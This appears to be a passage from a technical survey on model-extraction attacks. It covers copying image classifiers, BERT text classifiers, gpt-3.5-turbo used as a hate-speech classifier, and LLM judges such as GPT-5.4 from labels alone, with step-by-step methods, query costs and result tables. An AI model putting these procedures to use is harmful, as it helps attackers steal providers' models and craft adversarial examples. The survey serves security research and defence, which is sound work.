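A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. Its developers trained it on a very large collection of real, captioned images. An attacker who knows the target's class names can immediately generate a recognizable picture of a cat or a truck without querying the target.

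In the experiments described earlier, Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make the synthetic images. Their best fidelity with 10,000 queries against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch was 78.55%. This attack used a pretrained ResNet-18 as the substitute and active sampling, which accounts for about 5 points. Among label-only attacks with untrained generators, those that clearly did better used about 8 million queries.

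The attacker in that experiment trained only on pictures that the target had labeled. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also use the label that a generated picture gets from its prompt, such as "a photo of a cat". Before querying the target, their attacker generates 200,000 pictures from such prompts, shrinks them to the target's image size and trains a substitute on them, with the class names in the prompts as labels. The attacker then has the target label a small subset and trains the substitute further on it.

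The substitute reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before the first query, 81.51% after 5,000 queries and about 87.9% after 200,000. The target's accuracy was 93.92%. The first 5,000 queries added only about one point. When Shi and colleagues skipped the training on prompts, the substitute reached 47.9% accuracy after 5,000 queries.

They also report 84.22% accuracy at 10,000 queries, but do not state whether the target returned labels or probabilities. The accuracy fits labels, because their attack with probabilities had already reached 88.8% at 5,000 queries. The success rates for adversarial examples in the same experiment fit probabilities better. They rise to 99.32% at 200,000 queries, while at 150,000 queries the attack had reached 98.68% with probabilities and 70.79% with labels alone. The 84.22% is probably a label-only result, but this is less certain than for the 81.51% at 5,000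 queries.

An attack that works almost as well with no queries learns little from the target. The attacker has trained an independent classifier for the same ten classes, and it agrees with the target because both are usually right. By the earlier bounds, a substitute with 80.6% accuracy must agree with this target on at least 74% of test images and could agree on up to 87%. A fidelity of 78.55% after 10,000 queries is within that range, so on its own it doesn't show that the substitute learned anything specific to the target.

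The same caution applies to the smallest budgets that Shi and colleagues report. On ten ImageNet classes, their copy reached 73.64% accuracy with 30 queries, or about three labels per class, so nearly all of that accuracy must come from the generated pictures. DisGUIDE, which they use for comparison, reached 11.53% with 30 queries, but an attack that starts from random weights could hardly do better than guess with so few labels.

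Queries helped more on CIFAR-100, where the substitute's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 60.51% with 150,000 labels, compared with 79.89% for the target. The substitute learned much less from the pictures alone with a hundred classes than with ten, which left more to learn from the target's labels.

### Why the borrowed generator saves so many queries

With ten classes, a label carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so 30,000 labels carry at most about 12 kilobytes. An attacker who starts with no images and random weights has to learn what all ten classes look like from those 12 kilobytes. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that QEDG's images, like those of earlier attacks, have no recognizable content. An attacker with a diffusion model gets images of cats and trucks from the generator, and can use the labels to learn the target's decision boundary between them.

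The experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues help estimate how much each borrowed part contributes. Their SimpleNet substitute started from random weights and trained on the same Stable Diffusion pictures. Its fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch was 43.49% with 10,000 queries, 54.81% with 20,000 and 68.34% with 45,000, which suggests about 60% at QEDG's budget of 30,000. QEDG's fidelity was about 45.5%, so the better pictures may add around 15 points. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 76% to 77% at these larger budgets, about 16 points above the 60% estimated for SimpleNet. This split is rough because the networks and targets differ. At 10,000 queries, the pretrained substitute's fidelity was 30 points higher than SimpleNet's.

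Shi and colleagues trained their substitute only on synthetic images. Their results show that a substitute does not need pretraining on real photographs if the attacker generates enough images and uses the class names as labels.

Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, describe a "cold start" problem in which an untrained generator's first few thousand queries are noise. Their attack uses a frozen Stable Diffusion model, which builds pictures from compact lists of numbers called latents. The attack searches for latents whose pictures leave the target uncertain, then queries many slight variations of each. For a CIFAR-10 target that returned only labels, they report a fidelity of 41.5% after 2,000 queries, 68.9% after 10,000 and 83.1% after 100,000.

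These figures are hard to interpret. The search maximizes the entropy of the target's answer, but a hard label gives one class a probability of 1, so its entropy is always 0. Thesia and Suthar don't explain what the search maximizes instead when it has only labels. Their comparison also gives DFME a fidelity of 85.2% with 100,000 labels, but Beetham and colleagues' best label-only DFME copy had 68.40% accuracy, which would allow a fidelity of at most about 73%.

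### Better prompts and fewer wasted labels

Asking for "a photo of a cat" 20,000 times gives many similar cats. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, have a language model write more varied prompts. They attack models adapted with LoRA, a method that leaves a large pretrained network unchanged and trains only small matrices added to some of its layers. The attack runs as follows:

1. For each class name, the language model writes prompts that specify a subject, background, angle or pose, lighting and style. An image generator makes one picture from each prompt.
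2. The attacker trains a first substitute on ten pictures per class, using the class names as labels. This takes no queries.
3. In each round, the attacker generates 1.5 times as many new pictures as the round's query budget and runs the substitute on them.
4. If the substitute gives a picture the class in its prompt with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps that label and doesn't query the target.
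5. From the remaining pictures, the attacker queries those about which the substitute is least confident.
6. The substitute trains on both groups. During training, the attacker gradually shifts each label toward the substitute's own predictions, to reduce the effect of wrong labels.

The disagreement filter in steps 4 and 5 is a form of active sampling that also uses the prompt's class name as a second guess at the label, which requires no query. The table gives the copies' accuracy after 10,000 queries, with the filter and with random pictures. "Same" means that the attacker and provider started from the same pretrained network, and "different" means that the attacker used another one. The targets in the table returned probabilities. When targets returned only labels, the copies' accuracy usually fell somewhat if the networks were the same, and rose or fell if they differed.

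| Task | Target | Same, random | Same, filter | Different, random | Different, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 88.09% | 75.35% | 73.23% | 45.70% | 50.14% |
| 256 kinds of object | 94.47% | 87.62% | 89.30% | 51.75% | 65.01% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 85.52% | 82.38% | 82.61% | 59.18% | 65.07% |
| 101 foods | 91.07% | 79.00% | 80.57% | 43.16% | 44.53% |
| 102 flowers | 98.66% | 93.74% | 87.46% | 59.29% | 61.16% |

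The headline success rate of 96.60% is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's on indoor scenes, when both use the same network. Starting from the target's own pretrained network added 17 to 36 points, far more than the filter did. The filter added 1 to 13 points on all five tasks when the networks differed, but when they were the same it lowered results by 2 points on birds and 6 on flowers.

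The prompts also made a clear difference. With different networks and random pictures, removing the language model lowered accuracy from 59.18% to 47.09% on indoor scenes and from 45.70% to 39.20% on birds. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o raised accuracy to 63.58% on indoor scenes and 49.19% on birds.

### Where a borrowed generator should help less

A text-to-image generator can only draw what it learned from its training pictures and captions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that such generators can't depict some concepts in enough variety, and that classifiers trained on their pictures can do much worse than classifiers trained on real ones. Real photographs also gave the better result in one of their own comparisons, where *Knockoff Nets* reached 82.53% on foods by sending ordinary web pictures and StolenLoRA reached 80.57% with the same pretrained network.

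The problem should be worse for specialist images, such as tissue samples, X-rays or photographs of defects in a particular machine part. If the generator draws two diseases alike, the target will tend to give both the same label, and the substitute will be trained on few or no examples of the other disease. Class names can also be too uninformative to use in a prompt, such as "grade 3" or an internal product code, and a provider may define a category such as "offensive" by its own rules. None of these studies tested medical scans or classes with uninformative names. Their targets classified everyday objects, animals, food, scenes, house numbers and traffic signs.

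Attacks like QEDG don't depend on captions or meaningful names, so a borrowed generator gives an attacker less of an advantage on such tasks. But QEDG reaches only 22% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 200,000 queries, so it is not much of an alternative yet.

The attacker may also not notice that the pictures are inadequate. The attacker's own score on synthetic pictures is too high, as described earlier, and it barely changes as the copy improves. When Oliynyk and colleagues attacked the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, increasing the queries from 1,000 to 45,000 raised the ResNet-18 copy's accuracy on real test images from 66.06% to 77.10%. Its accuracy on the attacker's validation pictures rose only from 94.58% to 95.08%, so an attacker who relied on that score would stop after the first thousand queries.

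## Can text classifiers be copied from labels alone?

Attackers have copied text classifiers from labels alone, using anywhere from a few hundred to several hundred thousand queries. Most techniques for images don't carry over because text consists of discrete units. Attackers can't move a word 1% of the way from "good" to "bad" as they can make a pixel 1% brighter. They also can't use a halving search, which needs a midpoint between two inputs, because there is no midpoint between two sentences.

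Gradient steps have the same problem. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the attacker can compute the substitute's gradient with respect to those numbers. But a step along the gradient usually produces a list that matches no word, and the target accepts only words. Training a generator through the substitute is also difficult, because the generator must pick words from a fixed vocabulary and the gradient can't pass directly through that choice.

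However, the attacker can start with a pretrained language model. BERT, for example, learned to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabeled text. To build a classifier, a provider adds a small output layer and trains the whole network briefly on labeled examples. An attacker can download the same BERT, so their copy only has to learn the task.

### Sending random words to BERT

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked BERT classifiers for three tasks:

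- SST-2: is a sentence from a movie review positive or negative?
- MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?
- BoolQ: is the answer to a question about a paragraph yes or no?

The attacker had none of the targets' training data. It queried them with either real Wikipedia text or strings of words drawn at random from the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles. For MNLI, it made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. For BoolQ, it made the question from a starter such as "is" or "can" followed by random words from the paragraph.

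The table shows each copy's accuracy, then its fidelity. The number of queries matches the size of the target's training set.

| Task | Queries | Target's accuracy | Random words, probabilities | Wikipedia, probabilities | Wikipedia, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% | 91.3% / 94.2% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% | 77.1% / 80.9% |
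| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% | 66.0% / 73.0% |

Hiding the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by less than 1 point on every task, and its fidelity by at most 1.3 points. Krishna and colleagues conclude that hiding them is not a viable defense, but their comparison covers only Wikipedia text and large query budgets. The gap may be small because these tasks have only two or three classes and the target usually gives one class nearly all the probability. Most of the Wikipedia queries printed as examples in the paper got a top probability above 98%, so returning only the label removes very little information. The random-word examples for SST-2 more often got around 80%, so hiding the probabilities might hinder an attacker more there.

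Real sentences help most when the attacker can make few queries. With a tenth of the full query budget and access to full probabilities, the SST-2 copy reached 89.6% accuracy with Wikipedia sentences and 75.9% with random words. Increasing the full budget tenfold did not improve accuracy on SST-2 and added 1.5 points on MNLI.

### Why nonsense can work, and where it fails

A CIFAR-10 copy learned nothing from random noise, as described earlier, but random text still contains meaningful words. A nonsense string that includes "awful" can show how the target responds to that word, and individual words reveal much of a review's sentiment. A pretrained substitute can then generalize to related words such as "dreadful".

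A test on a question-answering model, which returned a passage of text rather than a class label, supports the importance of pretraining. Krishna and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answers. A pretrained BERT scored 90.6 when trained on real questions and 86.1 when trained on the target's answers to Wikipedia queries. A small network without such pretraining fell from 79.5 to 58.9 when Wikipedia queries replaced the real ones, with the target supplying the answers in both cases. As with images, the strength of the pretrained model mattered more than whether it matched the target's. On MNLI, BERT-large copied a smaller BERT-base target better than another BERT-base did.

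Much of a model's response to nonsense varies from one training run to another. Krishna and colleagues trained the target question-answering model five times, changing only the random seed. The versions' answers overlapped by 90.4 points on real questions but by only 41.2 on random words. Queries on which the versions agreed produced better copies, probably because those answers reflect the task itself. This could be a problem for active sampling with nonsense text, where a query on which models disagree may have no sensible answer to learn.

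Nonsense queries work badly when the label depends on how two texts relate. When the attacker paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences for MNLI, the target almost never labeled one as following from the other, and the copy's accuracy was 52.0%. When the attacker shuffled the words of the first sentence to make the second, the target mostly gave that label, and the copy reached 56.1%. Replacing three words instead produced a better mix of labels, and the copy's accuracy rose to 76.0%, or 77.8% when the attacker used only common words. The attacker therefore has to understand the task well enough to write queries that produce every label.

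BoolQ was the hardest of the three tasks. The label-only copy reached 66.0% accuracy, only 3.9 points more than always giving the more common answer. A question made of scrambled words has no right answer, and a yes or no reveals little about how the target processes a paragraph. Krishna and colleagues also suspect the target was too inaccurate for the copy to learn much from it. With 50 times as many Wikipedia queries and full probabilities, the copy reached 72.7% accuracy and 84.7% fidelity.

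There is less evidence that random-word queries work when the target returns only labels. Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 of them to label-only classifiers. Fidelity was 75.79% on short movie reviews, 53.23% on longer ones from IMDB and 35.50% on AG News, which sorts news into topics. About 89,000 Wikipedia sentences gave 86% to 90% on the same tasks. Their substitute was a small network that learned its word representations from scratch, so the poor results may be due as much to the lack of pretraining as to the lack of probabilities. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) used pretrained models, labels only and small query budgets, and also found that random words did not work well. Wikipedia text is free, so an attacker has little reason to use random words instead.

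### Choosing sentences that produce every label

Pal and colleagues tried two of their active-sampling rules on text, using 10,000 to 30,000 Wikipedia sentences and only labels. Averaged over three tasks and five budgets, k-center beat random choice by 2.1 points of fidelity and the uncertainty rule beat it by 1.9. The uncertainty rule did worse than random choice in only one of 15 comparisons, less often than on images. Some of these gains may be noise. The test set for short reviews has 1,066 texts, according to an earlier version of the work (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019, *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*), so one point is about 11 texts.

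Careful choice helps far more with only a few hundred queries, because most Wikipedia sentences have nothing to do with the target's task. MeaeQ selects sentences before sending any queries:

1. The attacker describes the task in a short statement, such as "This is a movie review."
2. A public language model trained on MNLI estimates, for every sentence in the collection, the probability that the statement follows from it. The attacker keeps sentences that score at least 0.95.
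3. A clustering algorithm sorts these sentences into as many groups as the attacker has queries, so that similar sentences fall into the same group.
4. The attacker queries the sentence closest to the center of each group and trains the substitute on the labels.

The table gives the average fidelity over ten runs, with BERT-base as both target and substitute.

| Task | Queries | Random | Uncertainty rule | MeaeQ |
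|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| IMDB | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| AG News | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

The hate-speech results show why random choice fails. With 191 random sentences, the copy's accuracy was 50.0% in every run, so it almost certainly gave every text the same label. Wikipedia contains little hate speech, and in an attack on an online detector, Dai and colleagues found that one label outnumbered the other by up to 30 to 1. Data-free attacks on images have the same difficulty when the generator never produces images of one class. On AG News, many Wikipedia sentences read like news, and selecting sentences helped less. Drawing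 random sentences in several rounds reached 81.1% with 360 queries, less than one percentage point below MeaeQ.

Dai and colleagues also tested how much relevant text helps by attacking the IMDB target with 320 random texts from different sources. Fidelity was 63.2% with Wikipedia, 76.5% with SST-2's review sentences and 84.7% with the target's own training reviews. MeaeQ reached 79.9%, so its filtered Wikipedia sentences worked better than random review sentences from SST-2. When they removed parts of the method on SST-2, they found that the relevance filter helped at every budget, while clustering helped less as the budget grew.

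The same approach works against a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a classifier. Dai and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo label about 1,531 texts as "Hate" or "Nohate". A copy based on RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model similar to BERT, reached 85.4% fidelity with MeaeQ, 76.6% with the uncertainty rule and 59.8% with random sentences. These are the best of ten runs, so a typical attack would do worse.

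### What the queries cost

Query fees are unlikely to stop such an attack. Using Google's prices at the time, Krishna and colleagues estimated that the 67,349 SST-2 queries would cost $62.35, or about 0.09 cents per text. At that rate, the 536 queries in MeaeQ's largest SST-2 attack in the table would cost about 50 cents.

Language models usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. If $N$ is the number of texts, $t$ the tokens per text and $p$ the price per million tokens, then

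$$\text{Cost}=\frac{N\,t\,p}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Suppose each text takes 50 tokens, including the answer and a share of the instructions, at a price of 1 dollar per million tokens. Classifying one text then costs 0.005 cents. The 1,531 texts in the hate-speech attack would cost about 8 cents, and 67,349 texts about 3.37 dollars. At ten times the price, the hate-speech attack would still cost less than a dollar.

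A limit on the number of requests may not help much either, because an attacker can use Dai and colleagues' prompt to put several texts in one request. At 20 texts per request, 1,531 texts take 77 requests.

### Copying a model that grades answers

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked judges that return a whole number from 1 to 10 as text, without probabilities. Such a judge is in effect a label-only classifier with ten ordered classes.

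Judges can also compare two answers or rank several, and the attacker wants to copy these abilities too. JudgeStealer uses all its queries to get scores. If three answers to one prompt score 8, 6 and 3, the attacker can work out the preferred answer in every pair and the full ranking without more queries. Comparisons derived this way matched the judges' direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average. The attacker can't work out the scores from preferences alone.

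The attack also uses the order of the scores. When the judge returns 7, the attacker trains the substitute on a target that puts most of the probability on 7 and some on nearby scores such as 6 and 8. This target is a guess at the soft label, which the judge doesn't return.

Language models also write part of each query. The prompts come from two public collections, Alpaca and GPT4All, and 25 models wrote the answers to be graded. The attacker selects prompts and answers that are varied, that leave the substitute uncertain, or that reveal its biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

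The table shows how often a copy based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small public language model, matched the judge. Each cell gives the figure for a baseline that queries randomly chosen examples, then that for JudgeStealer. These figures measure fidelity, though the paper calls them accuracy.

| Judge and prompts | Same score | Within one point | Same result for two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Alpaca | 25.0% / 38.3% | 48.7% / 59.1% | 56.3% / 77.1% |
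| GPT-5.4, GPT4All | 20.8% / 36.1% | 38.4% / 61.0% | 42.3% / 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Alpaca | 25.3% / 38.3% | 55.7% / 60.0% | 78.9% / 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT4All | 28.0% / 54.0% | 56.0% / 73.3% | 82.9% / 87.0% |

The headline figure of 73.3% for scoring counts scores within one point of the judge's, and 54.0% of the scores in that run matched exactly. With Alpaca prompts, the copy's scores differed from GPT-5.4's by 1.8 points on average, so the copy is much more useful for choosing between two answers than for reproducing grades.

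Prompt selection explains little of the gain. In the same test, JudgeStealer with randomly selected prompts gave the judge's exact score 37.4% of the time, less than one percentage point below the full method. Training only toward the exact score lowered this rate to 36.5%. Omitting the final round of training, which mixes scores, comparisons and rankings, lowered it to 27.3%. The baseline also divides its queries among the three kinds of judgment, so it has fewer scores to learn from.

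Even a small number of graded answers produced a partial copy. With 0.5% of the pool of 18,000 prompts for GPT-5.4, or about 270 graded answers, the copy's score was within one point of the original's about half the time, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 70% of comparisons.

The attacker gained much more when the judge also returned its written reasoning. Against GPT-5.4 with Alpaca prompts, agreement on pairs rose from 77.1% to 87.7%, although exact matches fell slightly, from 38.3% to 37.0%. The random baseline improved from 56.3% to 85.2% on pairs. Asking the judge to reason may also make its verdicts more predictable, so the text of the explanations may not account for the whole difference. Sun and colleagues also attacked UniRRM, a model built for grading, but it returns a continuous score, so it isn't a label-only target.

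### Finding out what an unnamed label means

MeaeQ's first step requires a description of the task, and some classifiers return only "0" or "1" with no documentation. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, work out what such labels mean. They present the method as a way to audit unknown classifiers and don't train a copy, but an attacker could use it to decide which texts to send. The target returns only labels, and a language model writes the first queries:

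1. The investigator takes words from WordNet, a dictionary that links related words, and has a language model write a sentence for each. The target labels the sentences.
2. A second model converts a sentence into numbers, adds random noise and converts the result back into a new sentence. By halving, the investigator finds the largest amount of noise at which at least 70% of the new sentences keep the original label.
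3. The investigator selects sentences that tolerate a lot of noise, are typical of their label and differ from those of other labels.
4. A language model proposes short descriptions of what the selected sentences have in common, and another model checks how many of the sentences fit each description.

There is no midpoint between two sentences, so the second step changes the numbers that represent them instead. It uses many queries because it makes several new versions of every sentence at each noise level.

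Du and colleagues tested classifiers for emotion, sentiment, spam, toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules). On average, the classifiers assigned the intended label to 92.24% of the sentences generated for it. This figure measures whether the sentences are reliable examples, not whether the method described the labels well. The descriptions were uneven. The method described "joy" as "joy, cheerfulness", but "jailbreak" as "fulfillment, prerequisites", which doesn't reveal the classifier's purpose.

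They also examined an undocumented two-label classifier from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and inferred that it separates negative from positive text. The example sentences fit this reading. The numerical comparison with known classifiers was less decisive, because label 0 was almost as similar to "not spam" (0.31) as to "very negative" (0.36). An attacker could read the example sentences, guess the task and collect texts on that subject to use as queries.

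## How much does withholding probabilities cost the attacker?

When an attacker with a large query budget copies a text classifier, hiding the probabilities lowers the copy's score by only about one point. The drop is usually larger for image classifiers. In most published tests on CIFAR-10, the copy loses between 2 and 18 points of accuracy or fidelity when the target returns only labels. On other image tasks the loss has been as high as 37 points, and in a few tests labels worked better than probabilities. Much of this variation comes from differences in the attacker's images and training method.

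### What a probability vector adds

Suppose a target with three classes gives a picture a probability of 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.08 for truck. An attacker commonly trains the substitute by minimizing the cross-entropy

$$L=-\sum_{j} q_j \log \hat p_j ,$$

where $q_j$ is the target's probability for class $j$ and $\hat p_j$ is the substitute's. If the target returns only "cat", the attacker has to set $q$ to 1 for cat and 0 for the other two, and the loss shrinks to $-\log \hat p_{\text{cat}}$. The table gives both losses for three answers the substitute might give.

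| Substitute's answer (cat, dog, truck) | Loss with the label | Loss with the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.30, 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 0.62, 0.08, 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.76 |

The first answer matches the target exactly, and the second has the wrong runner-up. Both have the same loss against the label, so training on the label can't correct the mistake. The third answer, which is far more certain than the target, has the lowest loss against the label. When the loss is computed against the target's probabilities, the exact match has the lowest loss possible.

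The same difference appears in each training step. The gradient of this loss with respect to the substitute's raw score for class $j$ is $\hat p_j - q_j$. If the substitute still gives every class a probability of one third, a step on the label raises the cat score in proportion to 0.67 and lowers the dog and truck scores in proportion to 0.33 each. A step on the probabilities raises cat by 0.29, lowers truck by 0.25 and lowers dog by only 0.03, on the same scale. With the probabilities, the substitute therefore learns from a single picture that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck.

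Probabilities also show roughly how close a picture is to the target's decision boundary, and they let the attacker estimate the target's gradient. Beetham and colleagues compared such estimates with the true gradient and found them much less accurate when the target returned only labels. Probabilities help the attacker less when the target is very confident, as on many text tasks, because they are then almost the same as a label.

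### Attacks tested with both kinds of answer

The table lists attacks on image classifiers that the same researchers ran both with probabilities and with labels alone. Where two query counts appear, the first is for probabilities. The results are fidelity for ActiveThief and InverseNet, and accuracy for the rest.

The five Knockoff Nets rows come from *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), in which Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated that attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The comparison tables in *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, supply DisGUIDE's result when the attacker receives probabilities, as well as the figures for three attacks not discussed earlier. These are InverseNet (Gong and colleagues, 2021), which reconstructs images resembling the target's training data, and two data-free attacks, ES Attack (2022) and one by Hong and colleagues (2023).

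| Attack | Task | Queries | Target's accuracy | Probabilities | Labels only | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveThief | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | not reported | 77.29% | 64.20% | 13.1 |
| InverseNet | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | not reported | 77.80% | 75.40% | 2.4 |
| Knockoff Nets, repeated | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 17.5 |
| Knockoff Nets, repeated | 43 traffic signs | 100,000 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.8 |
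| Knockoff Nets, repeated | 5 grades of eye disease | 100,000 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 4.6 |
| Knockoff Nets, repeated | 256 kinds of object | 100,000 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% | 26.6 |
| Knockoff Nets, repeated | 200 bird species | 100,000 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% | 36.8 |
| StolenLoRA, same pretrained network | 200 bird species | 10,000 | 88.09% | 75.35% | 67.00% | 8.4 |
| StolenLoRA, different network | 256 kinds of object | 10,000 | 94.47% | 51.75% | 56.69% | −4.9 |
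| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.92% | 88.8% | 81.51% | 7.3 |
| DFMS, from drawn shapes | CIFAR-10 | 20 million / 8 million | 95.59% | 91.24% | 84.51% | 6.7 |
| DFMS, from photos of 10 classes | CIFAR-10 | 20 million / 8 million | 95.59% | 90.88% | 85.53% | 5.4 |
| DFMS, from photos of 40 classes | CIFAR-10 | 20 million / 8 million | 95.59% | 93.96% | 92.06% | 1.9 |
| Dual Students | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 91.34% | 78.72% | 12.6 |
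| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10 | 20 million / 8 million | 95.54% | 94.02% | 87.93% | 6.1 |
| ES Attack | CIFAR-10 | over 1 million | 91.93% | 80.79% | 69.64% | 11.2 |
| Hong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 13 million / 6 million | 90.71% | 84.70% | 29.58% | 55.1 |

Three of these rows contain corrections to the comparison tables. The tables give ActiveThief's label result as 64.23%, but that run had 20 rounds of sampling, while the run with probabilities had 10. With 10 rounds, labels gave 64.20%. For the CIFAR-10 result by Atli and colleagues, the tables compare 53.6% with labels to 88.2% with probabilities, but the 88.2% comes from a different experiment with another training recipe. The matching figure is 71.1%, which reduces the loss from 34.6 points to 17.5. The tables also list 8 million queries for both versions of DFMS, but Sanyal and colleagues used 20 million when they had probabilities.

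The unequal budgets probably don't explain much of the DFMS loss. When Sanyal and colleagues tested smaller networks, accuracy with labels leveled off within 8 million queries, so another 12 million would likely have added little. If both versions had 8 million queries, the loss would probably be at most 6.7 points, since the version with probabilities would be unlikely to do better with fewer queries. Beetham and colleagues also ran both versions of DFMS, starting from shapes, and got 88.51% with probabilities and 79.61% with labels. They describe a further million queries as 5% of the total, which suggests that both versions had 20 million, and the loss was still 8.9 points.

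DisGUIDE's 6.1-point gap includes any gain the version with probabilities got from its extra 12 million queries. The 55-point loss for Hong and colleagues is too large to attribute to the query budget. DisGUIDE reached about 84% with some 4 million labels on a similar target, so the problem was probably how Hong and colleagues' attack used its labels.

An attacker who wants adversarial examples can lose more than these accuracies suggest. In the test by Beetham and colleagues described earlier, examples from the Dual Students copy fooled the CIFAR-10 target 91.04% of the time with probabilities and 62.21% with labels alone. That is a drop of 29 points, while accuracy dropped by 13. For DFMS the rate fell from 81.97% to 72.40%, about the same loss as in accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' attack, having only labels lowered the success rate by about 28 points. Good adversarial examples depend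 on the slope of the target's answers around each image, and labels reveal very little about that slope.

### Why the loss varies so much

An attacker who sees only labels loses less when the queries resemble the target's training data. The DFMS rows are the clearest evidence, because only the starting images change between them. The loss falls from 6.7 points with drawn shapes to 1.9 with photographs from 40 classes. A likely reason is that a network is usually confident about images like those it trained on, so its probabilities add little to the label. On an unfamiliar image, such as a chair, a CIFAR-10 classifier might give truck a probability of 0.35 and ship 0.30. The label "truck" leaves out this uncertainty and trains the substitute to be sure that the chair is a truck.

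InverseNet fits the same explanation. It beat ActiveThief by only half a point at the same budget when both had probabilities, but by 11 points when both had only labels. The two attacks had different targets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that good query images can replace most of what the probabilities provide.

Withholding probabilities also lowers the copy's accuracy by fewer points when the attacker has better images. With images of shapes, the DFMS copy was 4.35 points less accurate than its target when the attacker had probabilities and 11.08 points less accurate when the attacker had only labels. With photographs from 40 classes, the gaps were 1.63 and 3.53 points. Withholding probabilities therefore more than doubled the gap in both cases. Better images made the copy more accurate overall, but it is less clear that they reduced the proportional benefit of having probabilities.

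Atli and colleagues attribute the variation to the number of classes. A label from a target with 200 classes rules out 199 of them but doesn't rank them, while a probability vector does. Their two largest losses were indeed on 200 birds and 256 kinds of object. But the loss was 17.5 points on CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and 0.8 on traffic signs, with 43. (Their text describes the loss on CIFAR-10 as low or zero, which their own figures contradict.)

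The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. When Dual Students receives labels instead of probabilities, its copy of the target loses 0.1 points of accuracy on handwritten digits, 0.3 on house numbers, 3.2 on traffic signs, 10.6 on clothing, 12.6 on CIFAR-10 and 35.6 on CIFAR-100. The first five tasks have between 10 and 43 classes, and the loss does not track the number of classes. On digits and house numbers, the copy is nearly as accurate as the target even with labels alone, so probabilities can barely improve it.

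With more classes, the queries are also more likely to miss some. Atli and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 target classified few ImageNet photographs as "deer" or "horse". The copy with 88.2% overall accuracy classified 79% of horses correctly, compared with 96% for the target. For automobiles, the figures were 95% and 97%. As described earlier, missing classes do more harm when the target returns only labels.

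The traffic signs are an exception to the rule about similar images. ImageNet photographs look nothing like the signs in that dataset, yet the attacker lost only 0.8 points by using labels instead of probabilities. Atli and colleagues suggest this is because signs have simple features and vary little within a class. Their attacker also had a pretrained substitute and 100,000 queries. On the same task, ActiveThief used a substitute with random starting weights and 10,000 queries, and its fidelity fell from 86.90% with probabilities to 72.71% with labels. With 100,000 labels, it reached 91.42%. So at least part of the gap between labels and probabilities on this task comes from having too few labels.

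StolenLoRA's bird pictures are an exception in the other direction. Wang and colleagues measured how far each attack's queries were from the target's training data using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a standard network finds in two sets of images. Their generated birds scored 2.14, compared with 51.44 for the web photographs that *Knockoff Nets* used, where a lower score means closer. StolenLoRA still did 8.4 points worse with labels alone than with probabilities. Bird species differ in small details, so it is plausible that the target often gives a second species a meaningful probability even for a good picture, and that this second choice is informative.

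StolenLoRA sometimes did better with labels than with probabilities when the attacker and provider used different pretrained networks. On 256 kinds of object, accuracy was 4.9 points higher with labels, which Wang and colleagues call a marginal increase. They suggest that labels act as a regularizer, keeping the substitute from fitting the synthetic pictures too closely. A probability vector captures details of the target's response to a generated picture, including its response to artificial features, and training a substitute built on another network to reproduce those details may be wasted effort. They did not test this explanation separately. Still, the result is an exception to the finding in the *Attackers Can Do Better* survey that probabilities always gave better copies.

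### The loss counted in queries

An attacker who sees only labels can often make up for the missing probabilities by sending more queries. Pal and colleagues report fidelity with probabilities at 10,000 queries and with labels at several query budgets, so we can see how many labels give the same fidelity as 10,000 probability vectors. The table uses their best selection rule at each budget.

| Task | 10,000 queries, probabilities | 10,000 queries, labels | Labels needed to match |
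|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 82.13% | 73.51% | 15,000 to 20,000 |
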